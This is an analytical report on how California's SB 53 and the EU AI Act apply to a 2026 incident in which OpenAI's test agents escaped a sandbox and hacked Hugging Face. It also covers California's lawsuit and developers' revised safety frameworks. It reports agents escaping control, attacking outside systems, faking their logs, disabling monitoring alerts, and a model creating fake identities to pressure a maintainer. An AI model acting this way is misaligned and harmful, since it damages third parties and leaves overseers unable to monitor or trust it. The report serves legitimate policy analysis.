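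OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, and they reported in late August. Their work covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought they had done a good job but said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. The answer matters a great deal in law, because a company is in a worse position if it ignored warnings.

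### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that, in the state's view, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The table compares the facts of the attack with the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Facts of the July attack | What ruled it out |
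|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Nobody has reported a theft of OpenAI's weights | The act must result in "death or bodily injury" |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight | The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | OpenAI lost control of its agents | The loss must cause "death or bodily injury" |
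| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents faked parts of their logs | Arguable: the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

In the second row, the attack was of a kind that SB 53 covers, but it did far too little damage to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition specifically includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But if the clean-up cost Hugging Face $20 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 2% of the $1 billion in damage the definition requires.

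The third row is the most surprising because a loss of control did happen, but the words "death or bodily injury" excluded it. Even if the same agents had broken into 100 companies, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under this heading unless somebody got hurt.

The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, and the state's answer on it is open to question. The statute excepts only a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local described the exclusion more broadly, saying that SB 53 covers incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which would exclude the attack. OpenAI could argue that hacking and deception are inseparable, since a competent hacker covers their tracks. But agents that falsify the logs their own developer relies on are deceiving that developer, whatever the test was for.

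The dispute would then be about whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the episode made a disaster with 50 victims no more likely, because Hugging Face contained the attack and the agents were trying to get test answers. The opposing argument is that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company without their developer noticing, and the same conduct directed at a hospital network could kill people. The second argument seems stronger, because SB 53 concerns the risk, and a small loss on one occasion is weak evidence that the risk is small.

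Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood had published their findings. The Office's later statement to Mission Local did not discuss the logs. A spokesperson wrote that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not settle whether this incident should have been reported.

A duty to report might have made little difference to how soon officials heard about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did, well within SB 53's limit of 15 days from discovery. The duty would matter more when no victim can identify the attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* noted that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the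 other incidents that came to light over the summer either.

### Senator Wiener's response and the duty that remained

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He said that people had called him and his allies "doomers" and that these critics had turned out to be wrong.

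His legal claim is plausible. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. This included incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of harm on the scale the bill covered, so Wiener's bill would have left some of the same room for argument as the fourth kind of incident in SB 53.

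Newsom's office answered that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." That defence is weaker than it sounds, because legislators chose a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that California's legislators added the condition of physical harm while New York's bill at the time required a report when there was only a potential for serious harm.

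Besides pursuing legislation, Wiener joined two legislators from New York and Illinois in early September in calling on AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

A developer may still breach SB 53's duty to comply with its own framework when an incident falls outside the reporting rule. If OpenAI promised constant monitoring of dangerous tests in its framework and did not provide it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

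In the version of its framework that METR surveyed in 2025, OpenAI promised safeguards during development only for models at its "Critical" threshold. If that wording still applied in July 2026 and neither model had reached "Critical", OpenAI could run its test with the filters off without departing from that part of the framework. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the developer manages risks from internal use of its models, but a general description would give the Attorney General little to enforce.

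### Whether Article 55 covered a model still under test

Article 55's duties had applied for almost a year by July 2026, but the Commission could not fine a provider for breaching them until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and described Europe's response as silence.

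OpenAI would certainly object to a fine for conduct that ended before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weakness in OpenAI's testing persisted after that date, since that would be a continuing breach.

OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 did not cover the test. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. There is an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase to mean deliberate trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents inside a sandbox, so the Commission probably could not rely on the exception just because the sandbox failed.

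The Commission has two good answers. First, Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to mitigate systemic risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would lose much of its meaning if the duty began only at release. OpenAI could reply that the word refers to further development of a model already on the market.

Second, only one of the two models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Article 2(8) does not exclude a model that is already on the EU market, even if the provider is testing it again. Article 55 therefore probably covered OpenAI's handling of the released model, assuming that model was on the EU market, but it is much less certain that it covered the unreleased one. Agents running on both models took part, so a court might have to determine what each model did.

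This argument is weaker under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, because the Code's rule on unacceptable risk covers the decision to continue developing a model. A signatory that cites its sandbox as a reason to accept the risk has to consider whether the sandbox will contain the model. The Code is voluntary, though, so the Commission would still have to base any fine on the Act.

### Whether it was a serious incident

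Under the Act's general definition, the July attack was not clearly a serious incident. Nobody is known to have died or suffered harm to their health. Hugging Face is important to AI developers but not obviously critical infrastructure, and it contained the intrusion, so a "serious and irreversible" disruption would be hard to show. The Commission could argue that breaking into a company's servers does serious harm to its property, but lawyers would disagree about whether stolen credentials and copied datasets count as such harm.

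The most promising ground in the definition may be a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. If the agents had reached people's personal data, the Commission could argue that the attack broke such rules.

The attack fits the Code better because the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 16 July, the five-day reporting deadline fell on 21 July, the day it publicly disclosed that involvement. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

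European data-protection law places a separate duty to report breaches on the organisation that holds the data, and according to Mondaq, this duty is the same whether or not the attacker is human. Hugging Face might therefore have had to notify a regulator about a breach that OpenAI's agents caused. OpenAI's own legal position was much less settled. Computer-misuse offences are hard to apply when no person chose the target.

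The Commission's first public reaction was mild. At the end of July, an official told Soares that the AI Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while monitoring the market and the concerns of national regulators and citizens. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The Commission later took a harder tone and sent OpenAI formal questions. As of early December, the Commission was not known to have decided whether the attack was a serious incident or whether OpenAI had broken Article 55.

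### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could investigate the attack whether or not it met SB 53's definition of an incident. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October. In a press release about the subpoena, he wrote that AI companies have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development" or in service. His claim concerns risk mitigation and expressly includes the testing stage, where Article 55 is hard to apply.

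Other states were also pressing OpenAI. A coalition that Pennsylvania's attorney general joined contended that the attack showed a failure to test and deploy AI responsibly (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). But California was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's two main legal entities, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The first of his two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed agents to access other organisations' systems without permission.

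The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. The typical case is a factory whose fumes drift over a town. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains the factual allegations behind both claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed and without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. METR and Redwood had agreed not to judge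 how OpenAI handled that period. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, OpenAI may have to produce documents that the voluntary investigation left out.

Bonta says OpenAI has so far resisted, answering his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. When the October subpoena arrived, Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said it was glad to keep working with Bonta's office and would give it information about the incident.

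### What "more than 80" means

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement, he called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK pointed out that the incidents are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

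The difference may be large, because an agent that ignores an instruction and opens a forbidden file on OpenAI's own computers could count as a loss of control without affecting any outsider. Some of the known cases were more serious. The state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 80 resembled these without the details that Bonta says it has withheld.

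Even if all 80 cases were losses of control in the ordinary sense, SB 53 would require a report under that heading only for those that caused an injury. OpenAI gave the number to the Attorney General's office, which was investigating the company. A law meant to gather evidence about dangerous models could have required every large developer to report a simple count of such cases.

### Whether the state is suing under SB 53

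The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the first section of the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This could be a breach of SB 53's process duty if those policies are part of the framework that the Act requires a developer to publish and follow, but they may not be.

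The state could still use a violation of SB 53 as one basis for its first claim, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The state would not need such a violation, because a practice can also be unfair or fraudulent in its own right.

To use SB 53's rule on false statements, Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk or to its published framework, but under the Unfair Competition Law he can challenge an assurance about a sandbox's security without proving that a breakout could kill anyone. He can also ask for remedies that SB 53 lacks, including court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits that the court finds it gained through misconduct (disgorgement). Engadget reported that the state wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

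The fines are a smaller attraction, or at least a less predictable one, because the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted every user who had seen a misleading statement, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion.

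### General law as a duty to mitigate

The suit asks a court to impose a risk-mitigation duty, the kind of duty that the Legislature left out of SB 53. If the judge orders OpenAI to keep its agents inside a secure environment and monitor them, the company will have to reduce a risk. Public nuisance law is close to a risk-mitigation duty because the factory in the earlier example has to deal with its fumes even if it has warned the town about them.

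But the state has to show that a new kind of danger counts as a nuisance. A nuisance is usually a continuing condition, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Bonta therefore relies on the repeated incidents to argue that OpenAI's testing still threatens anyone with an internet connection. OpenAI can respond that most of those people have suffered no harm and that it has since changed the practices at issue. It told the press that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified the affected organisations and published its findings.

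Pusateri also complained that the state was targeting only OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. In September Bonta said that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

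Similar accidents at other companies would give OpenAI only a limited legal defence. If careful companies also lose control of their agents, the state will find it harder to prove that OpenAI was unusually careless. But if every major developer has identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Other companies' accidents are also irrelevant to whether OpenAI told the truth about its own safeguards.

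Even if California won completely, a court order would be a limited substitute for a statute. The order would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors would have to guess whether a court would treat them the same way. A judge with no technical staff would have to decide what a secure test environment is, perhaps from the testimony of opposing experts. And the state could sue only after something had gone wrong, whereas Article 55 lets the AI Office question a provider's safeguards before any harm occurs.

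As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegations, and no later filing was publicly known. The last reported development was Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he repeated his claim that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Safety statements as evidence of deception

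The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because OpenAI wrote much of the evidence. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape, and he contrasts these assurances with what happened in July. His claim judges OpenAI's conduct against statements meant to earn outsiders' trust, much as SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

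According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint also cites two admissions by OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Holding a company to its promises is good for the public if it makes the company promise only what it can deliver. But if a company's admissions are used against it, its lawyers may tell its researchers to publish fewer of them. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school warned of this in July, months before the lawsuit. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), he argued that policy should above all encourage rapid disclosure, and that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities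 for fear of punishment or a shutdown.

His argument is strongest for voluntary disclosure, such as the policy OpenAI adopted in September of reporting incidents even when their significance is uncertain. A company can drop a voluntary policy if it proves too damaging. This is a reason to make incident reports compulsory, and perhaps to limit how prosecutors may use them, as long as companies remain liable for the underlying conduct. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker saw a parallel in product recalls, where a manufacturer may discover a defect that neither customers nor regulators can observe. The public needs such a defect to be repaired as well as disclosed.

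When OpenAI discloses a risk in future, the disclosure can weaken a deception claim against it but strengthen a nuisance claim. If it had written before July that agents sometimes escaped from its sandboxes and that it did not always notice, Bonta would have had a much weaker case that the company deceived anyone about its testing. He would also have had written proof, for the nuisance claim, that it knew of the danger and carried on.

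## What developers changed after the duties took effect

Since August 2025 the leading Western developers have rewritten their safety documents to fit EU and Californian law. OpenAI has also paused training and held back a model, but it attributed those decisions to its models' abilities and its own security failures, and is not known to have cited a legal duty. In the same period Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

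Article 55 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2025, without fines for the first year, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that changed its practice in autumn 2025 therefore did so when the EU duties applied without fines and SB 53 was not yet in force.

### Which frameworks changed, and when

Developers adopted the first safety frameworks voluntarily, not because of either law. METR had counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025. Seven of them, including Amazon, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Naver, are not among the five companies that San Francisco Public Press counted as subject to SB 53. The laws could still change what the frameworks contained.

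The table lists the main revisions since July 2025. The dates come from the companies' announcements and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks.

| Date | Developer and document | Main content | Duties in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Revision of an existing framework | None; Article 55 was 19 days away |
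| 20 August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use and loss of control | Article 55 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Risk tiers, security and incident response | Article 55; SB 53 was 13 days away |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | New public goals and risk reports; no general pledge to pause | Article 55 and SB 53 |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control | Article 55 and SB 53 |
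| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models | Article 55 and SB 53 |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The risks named in the EU Code and SB 53 | Article 55 and SB 53 |

Misalignment, in Google DeepMind's row, means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Developers' changes only loosely matched the dates when the laws took effect. xAI's update came 18 days after Article 55 took effect, and Anthropic published its compliance document just before SB 53 did. But Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all revised their frameworks in April 2026, when no new duty began. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU. That is plausible, since the Commission's power to fine would begin four months later, but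 there was also alarm in April about Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.

### Separate documents for the regulators

Anthropic said it published its December document because SB 53 required it to publish a framework, and that much of the content came from practices it had followed for years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

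OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. It presented its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026), and kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The new framework serves both as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the one that OpenAI must write under the EU's Code of Practice.

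The laws clearly influenced the wording of these documents. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to SB 53's figures, and Anthropic's compliance document uses the same numbers. xAI's framework of August 2025, the version the Future of Life Institute graded, set its own threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

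OpenAI's choice of risks also follows the law. In February 2026, its safety report rated a new model on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under the Preparedness Framework. The May document instead covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must cover.

Some of the new headings have little under them. For cyber offence and weapons, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability with examples. For manipulation, it gives no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory", arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. OpenAI may be right, since an influence campaign is easier to spot in use than in testing. But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI has not met the requirement for manipulation unless the unredacted version that goes to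 the AI Office contains them.

If a company puts its most demanding promises in a separate, voluntary document rather than its SB 53 framework, the Attorney General will also find it harder to enforce them, and the company can withdraw them without the public justification that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's next revision is an example.

### Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under the earlier versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explained, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

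In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
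- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic and two competitors are equally advanced and one of the competitors has poor safeguards, neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. Anthropic may still decide to wait, but it has not committed to doing so. This is probably the situation in which a pause would hurt a company most and the old pledge would have mattered most.

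Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it was much harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment, in a report on protecting model weights, that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

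Another argument in the policy is that if a careful developer stops and the others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The competitive argument has some force, since one company's pause might do little for the world if others continued. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to stop is of little use if it lapses when stopping puts the company at a disadvantage. The first reason is better, because a threshold rule works poorly if nobody can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Even so, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and treated doubtful cases as crossings, as it says it had been doing.

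Version 3.0 also added commitments, nearly all about disclosure or process. Anthropic will publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. In certain circumstances, outside experts will review the report with few or no redactions and publish their views. The company will also publish safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grade its own progress toward them. It compared these goals to the transparency rules it had been advocating for legislation.

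Anthropic replaced a promise to mitigate risk with promises to analyse and disclose it, while Californian law required only disclosure and process. This does not show that California's SB 53 caused the change. Anthropic did not cite the Act as a reason, but mentioned it as evidence that its own policy had succeeded, because legislators had borrowed from that policy.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing the pledge. The Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary and outside the Act's reach, and it refers readers to separate compliance frameworks for the Act's requirements. Even if the pledge had been in the SB 53 framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. Two months before the withdrawal, Anthropic had written that the Act would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic withdrew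 its own pledge openly and published its reasons at length.

Anthropic has less freedom under European rules because, as a signatory of the Code, it may continue developing or offering a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The Code makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless, so a form of the old pledge still applies in Europe. It is weaker in that Anthropic writes the criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge them under Article 55.

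Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their promises to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Neither duty had taken effect by then, so the retreat had started before the laws could have influenced it.

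Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

The same policy is also one of the better-documented cases of a written commitment changing a safeguard. Anthropic says it developed filters to block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them before it could release more capable models. It switched them on in May 2025, before either duty applied. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and in version 3.0 of the policy Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them. It also says they came at a reasonable cost. Anthropic kept a specific promise to mitigate risk while doing so was affordable and withdrew it before keeping it became very expensive. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this behavior for a commitment that no penalty enforces.

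### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53's duty to comply came in February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The Act had taken effect about five weeks before the release. OpenAI treated the model as its first to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence that it had done so.

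Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model rated "High" without adding safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company listed several, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitoring and restricted access to the model's most advanced abilities. The accusation concerned a different set of safeguards, meant to prevent harm by the model itself rather than by its users.

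*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against a "High" cyber model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release and had therefore broken SB 53.

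OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the Act. It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and internal experts agreed.

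But OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the framework did not seem ambiguous to him.

OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not prove that the model had high cyber ability, but assumed that it did. It also could not measure the model's autonomy properly, but assumed from the substitute tests that the model fell short. Because of the second assumption, OpenAI did not have to add the disputed safeguards. It may have had good evidence for that assumption, but a company equally cautious on both points would have added the safeguards.

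The timing of OpenAI's explanation also weakens its case. The company clarified the framework in the safety report it published with the model, so a reader of the framework alone could not have known how OpenAI understood it. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days if the explanation changed the framework, but not if it only explained what the text had always meant. A court might have to decide which it did before considering whether the safeguards were missing.

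The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known, and the allegation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the Act only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

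A similar accusation would probably be harder to bring now. In the framework it has designated for SB 53 since May, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations adapted to a model's capability. The section on mitigations does not prescribe particular safeguards against misalignment for a model with advanced cyber abilities. The framework does rule out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable. It is unknown whether the February dispute influenced this wording. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one of California's choices in implementing the Act is how detailed these frameworks should be, so the state could still ask for more detail.

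### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

OpenAI made its most demanding known changes after the July attack on Hugging Face. In early August it warned that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said that raising security for testing and training had taken "substantial engineering work".

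On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents with its agents. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

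Both laws were in force, and from 2 August the Commission could impose fines. If OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable, the Code required it to reduce the risk before continuing. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development at the "Critical" threshold, the level at issue with Astra. OpenAI's conduct was therefore consistent with its commitments. But no regulator is known to have ordered any of these steps, and OpenAI gave security and its models' behaviour as its reasons.

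California probably could not have penalised OpenAI for carrying on. The framework that OpenAI designates for SB 53 applies to released models and covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI made its promise about safeguards during development in the other document.

In September OpenAI also adopted a policy of disclosing misaligned behaviour by its agents, even when the significance of an incident is uncertain. The policy goes well beyond SB 53, which California's officials did not think covered even the July attack. It also goes well beyond Article 55, which requires reports only of serious incidents. The AI Office had sent its first formal questions in late August, and California's Attorney General announced his investigation in September, so OpenAI had both legal and reputational reasons to appear open.

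### What outside graders found

Independent gradings let readers compare companies without relying on the companies' own explanations, but most of them assess documents. SaferAI reviewed the companies' frameworks, which were then voluntary, in July 2025, about two weeks before Article 55 took effect. It scored them on 65 criteria, each from 0% if the framework did not mention a principle to 100% if the company carried it out in exemplary fashion, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%.

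The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and company surveys up to 3 June. The institute averaged the grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The index's section on frameworks draws on SaferAI's indicators, but the institute's own reviewers did the scoring, so the results are not directly comparable with SaferAI's.

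| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade since winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework | Subject to SB 53, by the press count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Unchanged | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Lower | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Unchanged | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Higher | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Lower | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Unchanged | D- | No |
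| xAI | 0.65 | Lower | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Lower | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded before | F | No |

OpenAI's fall is uncertain, because the index gives its new overall grade as C in a table and C+ in the text.

The reviewers found that the five companies with frameworks had made them more comprehensive, but that thresholds were seldom quantitative and independent oversight was weak. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has not made clear who could halt a release without its executives' approval. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. A company can accurately describe its internal governance, as SB 53 requires, while leaving the final decision to the executives who want to launch.

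None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the main model that the index examined. These trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. Anthropic had run some for a model in early 2025, before either duty applied. Its explanation of version 3.0 suggests that companies might stop because a serious trial takes so long that a more powerful model is available before it ends. The delay makes the trials less useful for release decisions, but they are among the most direct evidence of danger, and neither law has led the companies to keep running them.

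The institute acknowledged that it had to assume companies' official reports were true. It also rewards disclosure, so a company can raise its grade without making its models safer. The reviewers are experts, but some have a stake in the debate. Sneha Revanur, for example, is president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

### Why it is hard to credit the laws

Brookings, a think tank, estimated that California's SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and the best-known of them are also subject to the EU law because they sell their models in Europe. No comparable group of frontier developers had to obey only one of the two laws, so a change at Anthropic or OpenAI after January 2026 could be a response to either law or to both.

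Legislators also based the laws on what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding American state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. When a law requires something most companies already do, their compliance is little evidence of its effect. SB 53 might still prevent companies from abandoning the practice later, but that benefit would be hard to observe because it is difficult to know which companies would have abandoned it without the law.

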